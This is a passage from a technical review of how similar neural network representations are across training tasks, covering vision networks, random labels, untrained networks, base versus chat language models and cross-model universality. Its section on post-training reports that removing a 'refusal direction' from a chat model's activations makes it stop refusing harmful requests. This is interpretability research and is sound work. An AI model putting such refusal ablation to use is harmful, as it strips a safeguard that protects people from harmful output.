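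The late layers differed as the losses would suggest. The SimCLR networks gave increasingly similar activations to two views of the same photograph. The supervised networks did not, apart from a small increase near the end, even though the researchers tested them with the milder alterations from their own training. Instead, the supervised networks moved sharply towards giving all photographs of one category the same representation. The SimCLR networks did so more slowly, and in both kinds of network a linear probe separated the categories better with each successive layer.

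Networks trained to match views therefore also learned a good deal about categories, but those trained on categories did not learn to match views. One likely reason is that these photographs mostly show a single object, which tends to remain recognisable after cropping and recolouring. Two crops from a photograph of a crowded street might contain different things, and matching them might depend more on the setting than on any one object.

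The SimCLR and supervised networks differed in more than their use of labels. The SimCLR networks trained for 1,300 passes through the data, compared with 300 for the supervised ones, and their training images were altered more strongly. The similarity in the intermediate layers is more convincing because it appeared despite these differences. The divergence in the late layers is harder to attribute to the labels alone, because the alterations could account for some of it. Training a classifier with SimCLR's alterations would separate the effect of the labels from that of the alterations.

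Supervised and self-supervised networks also behave similarly. In *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020) found that the self-supervised networks of the time tended to make mistakes on the same images as supervised ones and, like them, relied more on texture than people do. Most were also easily confused by noise, although SimCLR was an exception. This agreement makes it less likely that CKA missed a large difference in what the networks use, though it doesn't prove that their layers are alike.

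### Labels assigned at random

Random labels, unlike self-supervised targets, do not depend on what is in an image. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) gave each photograph a random label and trained networks until they had memorised the labels. The optimisation is the same as in ordinary training, but nothing in one photograph helps to predict the label of another.

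In one experiment, a network first learned random labels for 20,000 small photographs and then trained on 25,000 different ones. Between the two stages, the researchers rescaled the weights to their original size, because larger weights alone can speed up learning. In many settings the network still learned the new labels, real or random, faster than a network starting from scratch. It had evidently learned something useful about photographs in general, although its final accuracy on new photographs with real labels was lower than that of a network trained from scratch.

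A vision network trained on random labels can learn partly from the statistics of small image patches. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, so patches vary much more in some directions than in others. Maennel and colleagues proved that training on random labels makes the first-layer weights vary along the same main directions as the data, if the inputs have a Gaussian distribution and the starting weights favour no direction.

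The proof relies on symmetry, which two inputs are enough to illustrate. Suppose x<sub>1</sub> has a variance of 4, x<sub>2</sub> has a variance of 1, and they are uncorrelated. If we change the sign of x<sub>1</sub> in every training example, the new dataset is as likely as the original, because the distribution is symmetric and the labels don't depend on the inputs. A training run that would have ended with weights (w<sub>1</sub>, w<sub>2</sub>) now ends with (−w<sub>1</sub>, w<sub>2</sub>), so the two outcomes are equally likely. The average of w<sub>1</sub>w<sub>2</sub> therefore equals its own negative, so it is zero. The two weights are uncorrelated, like the two inputs, so the main directions of the weights match those of the data.

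This argument fails for real labels, because changing the sign of an input could make a cat no longer look like a cat. But the researchers found nearly the same alignment in the first layer after training on real labels. They explain that a three-by-three-pixel patch contains almost no information about the photograph's category, so at that scale real labels behave much like random ones.

They then tested whether this alignment explains the faster learning. They calculated the main directions of the image patches and drew starting weights from them, instead of training a network on random labels. They set the weights of the next layers the same way, using each layer's output as the data for the next. The table gives the accuracy of a small network on new photographs after it began training on real labels.

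| Layers with calculated starting weights | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 53% |
| First | 33% | 55% |
| First two | 37% | 56% |
| First three | 40% | 56% |

With all three layers, this worked as well as copying the layers from a network trained on random labels. The useful part of that training could therefore be calculated from the images without labels.

In some settings, however, training on random labels slowed later learning. The researchers traced this to units in the late layers, near the output, that had become too specialised. These units responded to very few new images, and a unit that never activates receives no gradient, so it can't adapt. Widening the network reduced the problem.

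These results suggest why networks with different targets resemble each other most in their early layers. Training on any target, even a random one, makes the first layer reflect the statistics of the images, while the later layers have to fit the particular labels. Random labels are therefore a useful control alongside random weights. If a structure appears after training on random labels but is absent from the untrained network, it depends on training but not on any relationship between images and labels.

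Random labels still impose a demand, because the network must tell 20,000 photographs apart to memorise their labels. Maennel and colleagues also avoided altering the photographs during training. If several altered versions of one photograph share a random label, the network learns to treat them as the same, which is a form of supervision. They point out that giving every photograph its own label and altering it heavily amounts to an early self-supervised method called Exemplar-CNN. The labels in that method are arbitrary, but the alterations still provide a useful target.

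### Face units in networks that never trained

In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) looked for units that respond to faces in AlexNet with random weights. Monkeys have neurons like this, and neuroscientists disagree about whether these neurons need visual experience to develop. The researchers showed the network 200 images from each of six classes (faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces), with similar brightness, contrast, size and position. They counted a unit as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to every other class (P < 0.001).

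Of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer, about 250 on average qualified as face units. False positives probably don't explain this number, even though the researchers didn't correct the threshold for the number of units. If units responded no differently to faces and chairs, only about 22 would pass that comparison in favour of faces by chance, and a face unit had to pass five comparisons. The face units also responded more strongly to several sets of faces that hadn't been used to select them.

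A more serious problem is that passing the test may not mean much. A random filter responds to some patterns more than others, and classes of objects differ in their patterns even when their average brightness is the same. With 200 images per class, a small but consistent difference is enough to be statistically significant. Among the units that Baek and colleagues examined in detail, 465 preferred faces and 772 preferred horns. When they tested a thousand classes of photographs, they found selective units for 39, mostly classes whose images clustered tightly in the network's activations. They conclude that faces may not be special, and that simple, consistent shapes tend to produce selective units. The inputs and the architecture are enough to produce this kind of selectivity.

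The title's claim about face detection also needs qualifying, because the analysis uses labels twice. The researchers used labelled images to choose the face units, then trained a classifier on the units' responses to separate faces from other objects. The classifier did nearly as well with only the face units as with the whole layer, and it could also detect faces from units that preferred other classes. The untrained network's activations therefore contained information that distinguishes faces from other objects, but only the trained classifier used it to detect faces.

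How training changed the face units depended on the images and labels. The table compares untrained networks with networks trained on three versions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A unit's selectivity is the difference between its average responses to faces and to other objects, divided by the typical spread of its responses.

| Training images | Face units found | Selectivity compared with untrained networks |
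|---|---|---|
| None | 4,267 | – |
| ImageNet without recognisable faces | 2,452 | Lower |
| Ordinary ImageNet, which contains faces but has no face category | 3,561 | Lower |
| ImageNet with a face category added | 3,585 | Higher |

All three kinds of training left fewer face units than there had been at the start. Selectivity rose in the remaining units when faces were a category, but fell when the photographs contained faces that the labels did not mention. This fall resembles the suppression that Hermann and Lampinen found. A researcher who examined only the trained networks would have wrongly concluded that training produced their face selectivity, when most of them had lost some of the selectivity they began with. The version without faces had a particularly low count of face units, but it also had half as many categories, so the missing faces may not be the only reason.

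### Number units and too few test images

The evidence for number-selective units is weaker. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, showed dot patterns to a network trained only to recognise objects and found units that responded most to a particular number of dots. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Number Sense in Untrained Deep Neural Networks*, reported such units in a network with random weights.

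Random networks could produce these units simply by summing the responses of other units. Adding dots to an image makes some units more active and others less active. Suppose that for one to five dots, one unit responds with 0, 3, 4, 4 and 4, and another with 4, 4, 4, 3 and 0. A unit in the next layer that sums them responds with 4, 7, 8, 7 and 4, so it looks tuned to three dots. According to *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, which reviews this research, both groups found that sums of this kind could explain their number units.

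But whether the units count as number-selective at all depends on how many images the test uses. A larger number of dots usually covers more of the image, so researchers use several sets of patterns that control for area, spacing and similar properties. A unit counts as number-selective only if its response changes with the number of dots and not with the type of pattern. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that Nasr and colleagues used only seven images for each combination of number and pattern type. In its repeat of the test with 20 images, only about 2% of units still passed, and with more images none did.

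The effect disappears with more data, probably because the test requires the type of pattern to have no detectable influence, and small samples make real influences easy to miss. With enough images, slight effects of area or spacing become significant and the unit fails the test. The test for face units has the opposite bias, because it requires only a detectable difference, and more images make small differences easier to detect.

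The critics added that the same analysis, with few enough images, would find number units even in a random network, an absurd result that they thought exposed a flaw in the method. Kim and colleagues soon presented much the same observation as a discovery about the origins of number sense. The criticism was aimed at earlier work, so it doesn't refute theirs. They also report that the units' responses can be used to distinguish numbers independently of simpler visual cues, which is better evidence than a count of selective units. But an untrained network can't settle the question if the test selects units for the wrong reason, because the fourth possible cause, the analyst's method, would affect trained and untrained networks alike.

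Training does seem to change number-selective units. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* also found them before training, but most preferred numbers at the extremes of the range, and a third preferred an empty image. After the network was trained on object recognition, the units' responses were less variable, and they preferred middle numbers more often, as neurons in the brain do.

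Random weights also have clear limits. In *Challenging the Classical View*, a classifier using an untrained network's activations identified facial expressions from an unfamiliar angle with about 16% accuracy, close to chance, though this is a much harder task than separating faces from flowers. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) compared nine architectures with brain scans of people looking at 62 images. Training on object recognition increased the share of explainable variance that the networks accounted for by 57%. Once the researchers had also reweighted the features to fit the brain data, all nine architectures did equally well. The untrained networks already had a substantial part of the structure, but training added to it in every case.

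### Why the task mattered more with controlled images

Changing the training task made much less difference with rendered objects and in navigation than with Hermann and Lampinen's controlled images, partly because of which layers were examined. The probes for shape, colour and texture were applied to upper layers, which is also where networks trained on distance diverged from those trained on category. The controlled images might have shown smaller effects too if only the first few layers had been compared, because filters there follow the statistics of small patches.

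The variety of the images probably matters too. A network can learn to name the colours in the Trifeature images without learning much else, but a network that estimates the distance of several hundred kinds of object, in any pose and against many backgrounds, needs more general features. Consistent with this, Xie and colleagues found that more varied training images often made networks more similar, including those trained on the same target from different seeds.

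But variety alone doesn't prevent suppression. Colour varied fully in the images used to train networks on shape, and training still suppressed it. The bigger difference is probably how much the tasks overlap. Colour and shape are independent in the Trifeature images, whereas distance, translation, rotation and category all depend on the outline of the same object, and a robot needs much the same vision to find a fridge as to find a chair. As with Park's geometric tasks, the similarity may reflect only these shared demands.

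The rendered images could provide a stricter test. Xie and colleagues placed their objects in ten indoor and outdoor scenes, and a network trained to name the scene could ignore the object. If a probe still recovered the object's category better from that network than from both an untrained network and one trained on random labels, shared task demands would no longer be a good explanation.

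## Language models before and after post-training

Retraining a large language model from scratch on a different task is too expensive for most researchers. But developers change the task partway through training, and some publish both the model from before the change and the finished chat model. Comparing the two can show whether a structure in the chat model came from the later training or was already there.

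In the first stage, *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text, where a token is a word or part of a word. If it gives the correct token a probability p, the loss is −log p, and training lowers the average loss over a very large amount of text. The result is a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it might answer or write more questions. *Post-training* turns the base model into a chat model. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model still predicts the next token, but the text consists of dialogues with responses to imitate. Developers may then train the model on pairs of responses, making the one people preferred more probable, or reward it for correct answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems.

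A chat model starts from its base model's weights, and post-training typically uses far less compute than pretraining. The two models should therefore be similar even if chatting requires none of the structure they share, just as lazily trained networks resemble their random starting points. Finding a structure in the base model shows that post-training didn't create it, but not that the chat model needs it.

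### A probe fitted on one model and tested on the other

To look for a chat model's structure in its base model, a researcher can:

1. Give both models the same inputs, with the same formatting.
2. Record their activations at the same layer and the same position in the text.
3. Fit a probe on the base model's activations for some of the inputs.
4. Test that probe on both models' activations for the remaining inputs.
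5. Fit a second probe on the chat model and test it there, to see how well a probe of this kind can do.

Step 4 would usually fail for two networks trained from different seeds, because a direction in one has no particular meaning in the other. A chat model starts from the base model's weights, so directions can keep the same meaning in both. If the base probe works as well on the chat model as the chat model's own probe, both models encode the property in much the same way.

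Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, looked for a truthfulness direction. They compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with a version that had only supervised fine-tuning and with the finished chat model. The models read simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", each preceded by two true and two false examples, and had to answer "TRUE" or "FALSE". To find the direction, the researchers subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. They fitted this probe on five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth.

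| Test statements | Base probe on base model | Chat probe on chat model | Base probe on chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their countries | 81.1% | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish–English translations | 97.2% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors | 92.7% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Classes of animal | 97.2% | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Symbols of chemical elements | 92.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| Assorted facts | 77.1% | 82.5% | 80.9% |

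The base model's probe did better on the chat model than the chat model's own probe on three of the six sets. Adding the base model's direction to the chat model's activations changed its answers about as effectively as adding the chat model's own. The direction therefore existed before post-training, but it is less certain that it represents truth. The probe used the last position of the prompt, where the model was about to answer, so the direction may partly encode which of the two answer words comes next. Statements that don't ask for a verdict would test this better.

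Du and colleagues also copied activations from a true statement into the model while it processed a false one, and measured how far this moved the answer towards "TRUE". The layers and positions where this worked were almost the same in the base and chat models, with correlations of at least 0.98. Copying activations from the base model into the chat model nearly always worked, but copying them the other way often failed. The chat model could still use the base model's representations of facts, but it had also developed some that the base model couldn't use.

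The results for refusal were quite different. The refusal direction was the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. Removing it from a chat model should stop the model refusing harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones. The table gives the share of the chat model's responses that began with a refusal.

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, direction added |
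|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Chat model | 1% | 100% |
| Model with only supervised fine-tuning | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction, but the base model already refused 21% of harmful requests without any intervention. Adding its own refusal direction made it refuse 59% of harmless ones. Adding the same direction to the model with only supervised fine-tuning made that model refuse 85% of harmless requests, although removing the direction didn't stop it from refusing harmful ones. Kissane and colleagues had earlier found that a chat model's refusal direction also works in its base model. Post-training may therefore have linked harmful requests to a response that the base model could already produce. A researcher who only compared the base and post-trained directions, which have a low cosine similarity,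 could easily have missed this.

### One dictionary for two models

Sparse autoencoders can find differences that nobody thought to probe for. For each token, an autoencoder computes a strength f<sub>j</sub> for every feature j, and nearly all of these strengths are zero. It then reconstructs the network's activations by multiplying each feature's direction d<sub>j</sub> by its strength and adding up the results. The set of directions is called a dictionary.

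A *crosscoder* learns one dictionary for two models. It reads both models' activations for the same token and computes a single set of strengths, but each feature has a separate direction in each model. Apart from a constant offset, the reconstructions are

base activations ≈ Σ f<sub>j</sub>d<sub>j</sub><sup>base</sup>

chat activations ≈ Σ f<sub>j</sub>d<sub>j</sub><sup>chat</sup>

If a feature exists only in the chat model, its base direction is useless and should shrink to zero. Researchers had therefore taken a zero-length base direction as a sign that post-training introduced the feature.

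In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that this inference often fails. They trained a crosscoder on the middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using web text and dialogues. To keep most strengths at zero, the original method adds an L1 penalty to the loss, equal to each feature's strength times the combined length of its two directions. With this penalty, 3,176 features appeared to exist only in the chat model. Minder and colleagues identified two ways a shared feature could end up in this group.

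They call the first *complete shrinkage*. Suppose that whenever a feature is active, it contributes 1 to the chat model's activations and 0.3 to the base model's. If the crosscoder reconstructs these contributions as c and b, its loss is

(1 − c)² + (0.3 − b)² + λ(c + b)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The loss is lowest when each contribution is λ/2 below its true value, or zero if that would make it negative. With λ at 0.6, c is 0.7 and b is 0. The feature then looks specific to the chat model, although the base model has it at nearly a third of the strength.

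The second is *latent decoupling*. A feature that is equally strong in both models can be stored as one shared entry with two directions of length 1, or as two entries, one for each model, that are always active together. At a strength of 1, the penalty is 2 in both cases and the reconstructions are identical, so training does not favour the shared entry. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, in which a supposedly chat-only direction and a supposedly base-only direction were exactly parallel.

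To detect both problems, they calculated which multiple of a feature's chat contribution best fits the base model's activations, did the same for the chat model, and divided the first multiple by the second. In the example of shrinkage, the chat contribution is 0.7, so the multiples are 0.3/0.7 and 1/0.7. Their ratio is 0.3, which is the feature's true relative strength in the base model. A feature specific to the chat model should have a ratio near 0. They applied the test separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its errors to distinguish the two problems, since a decoupled feature is still in the base reconstruction and a shrunken one is in the base error. Most of the 3,176 features failed at least one of these tests.

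They corrected this with BatchTopK, a different way of limiting the number of active features. It keeps the strongest features in each batch, about 100 per token on average. It has no penalty on length, so nothing pushes a weak base direction to zero, and storing one feature as two entries now uses up two places. Most of the features labelled chat-only in this crosscoder passed both tests.

To test whether the features affected behaviour, the researchers added the features' chat contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's normal ones. They took the 3,176 features from each crosscoder that looked most specific to the chat model and divided them into halves by the relative length of their directions. Near the start of a response, the more chat-specific half from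 the BatchTopK crosscoder closed 50% of the gap, compared with 6% for the other half. For the original crosscoder, the more chat-specific half did no better than the other. When Minder and colleagues ranked its features by the corrected ratios instead, the top half did almost as well as BatchTopK's. The original crosscoder had therefore found real differences between the models, but the relative lengths didn't identify which features captured them.

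With either crosscoder, using every feature closed 78% of the gap near the start of a response and 59% over full responses. But over full responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than their features did. A list of chat-only features therefore leaves out much of what post-training changed.

Many of the BatchTopK features were easy to interpret. Some responded to harmful requests, one to false statements by the user, and another to questions about the model's own feelings. However, 40% were active mainly on the markers that separate dialogue turns. Those markers may have been rare or absent in the base model's training data, so part of the difference could come from unfamiliar input rather than a missing concept. Minder and colleagues acknowledge the more basic limitation that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature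 from an old one that has started to respond to different inputs. The results for refusal suggest that this distinction matters.

### Features without any training

Even a feature that both models share may not have been learned. Heap and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders often score about as well on transformers with random weights as on trained ones. They studied Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published snapshots from throughout training. Their untrained baselines included each model's starting weights and versions in which they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. One of these versions kept the trained word vectors.

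To score a feature, a language model was given a short description of the feature and had to judge whether the words marked in new text were the ones that activated it. This is easy when a feature responds to a single word, because a description such as "the word *jump*" fully describes it. That helps explain the high scores for random models, whose features mostly responded to one or a few words.

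The results also depended on the choice of baseline. On several measures, the re-randomised models were closer to the trained ones than models with the actual starting weights were, perhaps because they kept the overall size of the trained weights. Random weights at the trained scale may therefore be the stricter control. The effect varies with the model and the data. The smallest random models scored relatively low, and earlier work had found that these scores distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers. In models trained on chess games, autoencoders found much more meaningful structure after training than before. Heap and colleagues think language may be different because many of its concepts, like its words, are rare, so a random network only has to preserve a pattern already in the input.

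### Following a structure through pretraining

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 snapshots each of two Pythia models, rather than on a base and a chat model. Some features, mostly ones that respond to particular words, were present before training, when the weights were still random. They weakened and recovered around step 128, then slowly faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Features that depend on the previous word appeared mainly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and those that track repeated sequences or wider context mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes a similar change from features that detect word fragments such as "-ists" to features for whole groups of words, such as nouns formed from verbs.

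Around step 1,000, most features' directions also turned almost at right angles to their earlier ones. A probe fitted before that point would probably fail afterwards, even for a property the model encoded throughout. Comparing snapshots therefore requires a new probe for each one, which comparing base and chat models does not. Ge and colleagues' crosscoders penalise the length of directions, so some weak features may have seemed to form later than they did. However, the researchers used linear probes to check that length is a reasonable guide to strength.

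These studies show when a feature is present, but they don't show whether next-token prediction requires it at that time. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, tried to measure this more directly. At each position in a text, they calculated the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, which gives the direction in which a small change would affect the prediction most. They then measured how much of the squared gradient lay along the directions a probe uses for some property. If a probe uses k of a layer's d dimensions, random directions would capture a share of k/d on average, so they defined

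engagement = log<sub>2</sub>(share captured / (k/d))

If a probe uses 1% of the dimensions and captures 4% of the squared gradient, its engagement is 2. The researchers subtracted the engagement of a probe trained on a control task, to remove the effect of memorising words.

They measured this quantity, which they call Concept Energy, for 12 properties at 19 snapshots of two Pythia models. It first peaked before decodability rose fastest for 11 of the properties in the smaller model and nine in the larger. But some properties had several peaks and the researchers always used the earliest, which weakens the evidence that pressure from the loss comes first.

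Decodability usually rose during training and stayed high, but for most of the grammatical and semantic properties, Concept Energy peaked between steps 64 and 1,000 and then declined, though it stayed positive. How easily a probe decodes a property from a finished model is therefore a poor guide to how sensitive the loss still is to that property.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed the overall shape of the representation through both stages. If p<sub>i</sub> is the share of the variance along the i-th principal direction, their effective number of dimensions is

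exp(−Σ p<sub>i</sub> ln p<sub>i</sub>)

which serves the same purpose as the participation ratio in the grid-cell research. In pretraining, this number fell quickly, then rose two- to threefold, then fell again. In post-training, the direction of change depended on the task. Supervised fine-tuning and training on preferred responses spread the variance over more directions, while rewards for checkable answers concentrated it.

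Such a measure can't show what the directions encode, and the directions with the most variance may matter least. When Li and colleagues removed the ten highest-variance directions from the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, its accuracy on multiple-choice science questions barely changed, from 89.6% to 89.3%. When they kept only those ten, accuracy fell to 20.2%. A similarity score such as CKA, which gives most weight to the highest-variance directions, could therefore miss much of what post-training changes or preserves.

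### Places and dates from word co-occurrence

A structure that forms during pretraining may come from the text itself rather than from the demands of predicting it. The best-known case is in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), where Gurnee and Tegmark used linear probes on Llama-2 to predict the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures, artworks and news headlines. They took the results as evidence that language models learn more than superficial statistics, and called the representations "the basic ingredients of a world model".

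Barenholtz tested this claim on their own lists of places and people. His static word vectors, which predicted coordinates fairly well, also predicted historical figures' year of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57. Static vectors for whole Wikipedia articles did as well as Llama-2-7B. The language models outperformed word vectors mostly by placing people in the right century. None of the representations ordered people well within a century, as a timeline should.

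He then applied the same test to claims about inner states. Other researchers had decoded pain from 25 open models and the emotions of fictional characters from Claude Sonnet 4.5. With static vectors, a pain sentence scored higher than a closely matched control sentence 85% to 88% of the time. The original emotion stories were not available, so he used new ones written to the same instructions, which included never naming the emotion. Static vectors still distinguished stories about one emotion from stories about others 84% to 88% of the time. A story that avoids the word "grief" still contains many of the words that accompany it. But the original studies also found that the emotion and pain representations affect what the models do, which static vectors can't explain.

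Karkada and colleagues, who traced the circle of months and the map of cities to waves in word co-occurrence, also predicted how strong each wave should be. If the co-occurrence of two months, relative to chance, falls off exponentially with the time between them, the variance of the n-th pair of waves is proportional to

1 / (1 + σ²π²n²)

where σ is how slowly it falls off, in half-years. For many evenly spaced dates and a σ of 1, the first pair has about 59% of the variance, the second 16% and the third 7%. The first pair forms the circle of months, and the faster waves add ripples to it. For historical years, a linear probe can read a rough date from the slowest wave and a more precise one by adding faster waves. These predictions closely matched both word vectors and the internal representations of large language models.

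*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) extends the explanation to hierarchies of concepts, such as kinds of animal. It counts how often English nouns in Wikipedia occur within 16 words of each other, giving closer pairs more weight. The counts contain almost no grammar because they don't record which noun comes first, and the paper removes all other words before counting.

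Co-occurrence is clearly enough to produce this geometry in word vectors, because they are trained on nothing else. The evidence for language models is less direct. A close match shows that a model's geometry is what these statistics would produce, but the statistics depend on where places are and when people lived, so a model that learned locations in some other way might match them too. Karkada and colleagues deleted the sentences that mention two months from the training text for word vectors, not for a large language model. Barenholtz's comparison can't show why Llama-2 does better than static vectors, because the two differ in the amount of text, the training objective and the architecture as well as in the use of context.

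Transformers can also learn maps from information other than co-occurrence. Park's networks learned maps of numbered cities from the answers to geometric questions. A model could learn a map either way from ordinary text, which contains distances and directions as well as names that tend to appear together. But any model trained on ordinary text is exposed to its co-occurrence statistics, so two such models could well share the circle of months and a rough map of the world even if they were trained for different purposes.

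## What large collections of trained models share

Similar training text is a less obvious explanation for agreement between models when one of them has processed only images. Huh and colleagues compared image networks with language models and found that their representations agreed somewhat, and agreed more when the models were more capable. They proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that networks with different objectives and different kinds of data are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only the shadows of real objects, with images and text as the shadows in this case.

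### Counting shared neighbours

To compare an image network with a language model, Huh and colleagues used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they listed the ten other pictures whose activations in the image network were most similar. They did the same for its caption in the language model. Their *mutual nearest-neighbour score* is the share of the two lists that matches, averaged over all n pairs:

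(1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> |A<sub>i</sub> ∩ B<sub>i</sub>| / k

Here A<sub>i</sub> and B<sub>i</sub> are the two lists for pair i, and k is their length. With 1,024 pairs and lists of ten, unrelated representations would score about 0.01. The highest score was 0.16, so on average fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

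Their main evidence was that the better a language model predicted text, the more neighbours it tended to share with image networks. They also compared 78 image networks with each other and found that those that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had similar representations, while the weaker ones varied more.

One proposed cause is the Multitask Scaling Hypothesis, which Park tested with geometric tasks. Huh and colleagues also suggest that larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one, and that networks tend toward simple solutions, more strongly as they get larger. Both suggestions assume that different objectives have much the same best or simplest solution, which is a large part of what supporters of the hypothesis have to show.

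They also give a mathematical argument. Some contrastive methods train a network until the dot product of two representations approximates, apart from a constant, how often the two inputs occur together compared with chance. Static word vectors encode the same comparison. If every event in the world corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one sentence, then images occur together as often as their matching sentences do, so a network trained on images and a network trained on sentences arrive at the same dot products.

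Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real data break the one-to-one rule, since no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". The argument also holds only if each event appears at the same rate in both datasets. Photographs of ski resorts and guidebooks to deserts come from the same world but have different co-occurrence statistics, so networks that learned them perfectly would still differ. By this argument, networks should therefore converge on whatever their datasets have in common, which may not be an accurate picture of the world.

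### Why existing models are weaker evidence

In a controlled comparison, the researcher chooses what differs between networks. Developers of existing models made their choices for other reasons, and those choices were often the same. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* that GPT, Llama and PaLM were all trained on Common Crawl, a huge copy of the web, as well as on Wikipedia and books. Many models also share an architecture and an objective. More capable models tend to be larger and trained on more data, so a correlation between capability and representational similarity isn't enough to tell which of the three matters.

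Image networks and language models are also less independent than they seem, because people tend to photograph and write about the same things. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a related bias in research, where people often aim for human-like systems and favour designs that suit the available hardware. Adding more models of the same kind makes the average more precise but doesn't remove any of these common causes.

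### Recurring dimensions in 162 vision models

A single similarity score also doesn't show what the models have in common. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, examined this with 162 models and 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object. They calculated a score for each separate dimension of a model's representation:

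1. Record the activations in the model's next-to-last layer for every photograph, and build a table S of how similar each pair of photographs is, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Find a table W, with one row per photograph, 50 columns and no negative entries, such that WW<sup>T</sup> is as close as possible to S. Each column is a dimension, and its entries show how strongly each photograph belongs to it.
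3. Match the 50 dimensions one-to-one with those of another model, choosing the pairing with the highest total squared cosine similarity.
4. Average each dimension's squared similarity to its partners across all the other models, and correct for chance by shuffling the photographs.

The result is the dimension's universality score, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means the dimension recurs perfectly everywhere. The 8,100 dimensions scored between 0.0003 and 0.54. Even repeated analyses of the same model from different random starts typically agreed only to 0.84, so the top score was 64% of what was realistically possible.

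Random noise, raw pixels and untrained networks all scored near the bottom of the measure. The photographs, the method of analysis and random weights are therefore not enough to produce the recurring dimensions. Untrained networks may still resemble each other in other respects, as they did on Hermann and Lampinen's images.

Mahner and colleagues showed raters the 64 photographs that scored highest on each of 1,059 dimensions. The raters found no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal. About 80% of the most universal dimensions grouped photographs by a concept such as animals or food, sometimes together with a visual property such as colour. However, removing a universal dimension did no more damage to the reconstruction of a model's similarity table than removing a model-specific one, so a large part of each model's structure is specific to that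 model.

The researchers conclude that no single choice of architecture, objective or training data explains universality. Their cleanest comparison of tasks used ResNet-50 networks trained on the same images, each for a different visual task. In that comparison, the type of task still accounted for about 60% of the variance in the networks' average universality. Networks that classified objects or scenes scored highest, and those trained on two-dimensional tasks such as removing noise scored lowest. Some of the comparisons that found no significant effect involved only nine or ten networks, too few to rule out a sizeable effect.

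Universality also depends on which models are in the collection. Sixty-four of the 162 models had learned to classify the same set of ImageNet photographs. A dimension that recurred perfectly in all 64 and in no other model would score 63/161, or 0.39, well above the median of 0.22 that Mahner and colleagues report. The highest scores must come from a wider group of models, but a moderately high score could reflect one popular training task.

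The comparison with biology somewhat supports a broader explanation. Models with more universal dimensions better predicted recordings from the macaque inferior temporal cortex (r = 0.74), even though macaques don't learn from ImageNet labels. They also better predicted human judgments (r = 0.76). But training nine models further to match human similarity judgments raised universality in eight of them. Human judgment could therefore be a common cause, since it also shapes the labels and photographs that most models learn from. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their models mostly suit tasks people find useful and that their photographs show everyday objects.

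### Changing the data and the task separately

To test common causes directly, Li and colleagues trained pairs of small networks and controlled what each pair shared. In one experiment, both networks learned the same categories, and the researchers varied the fraction of training images they shared. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred categories, the fitted CKA rose from 0.45 when no images were shared to 0.57 when all were.

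In another experiment, every network received the same images, each showing a coloured shape and a digit, and only the labels differed between networks. The design resembles Hermann and Lampinen's, except that labels could combine several features. The CKA values below come from the researchers' fitted line.

| Labels learned by the two networks | Categories per network | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Shape for one, digit for the other | 8 and 10 | 0.01 |
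| Two features each, one of them in common | 80 to 100 | 0.33 |
| Shape, digit and colour for both | 800 | 0.65 |

The number of categories grew along with the overlap, so the higher scores may partly reflect more demanding tasks. Comparing pairs of networks that both learned only shape would help separate the effect of overlap from that of more demanding tasks. Even so, the networks in the first row had almost nothing in common by this measure, although they were trained on identical images.

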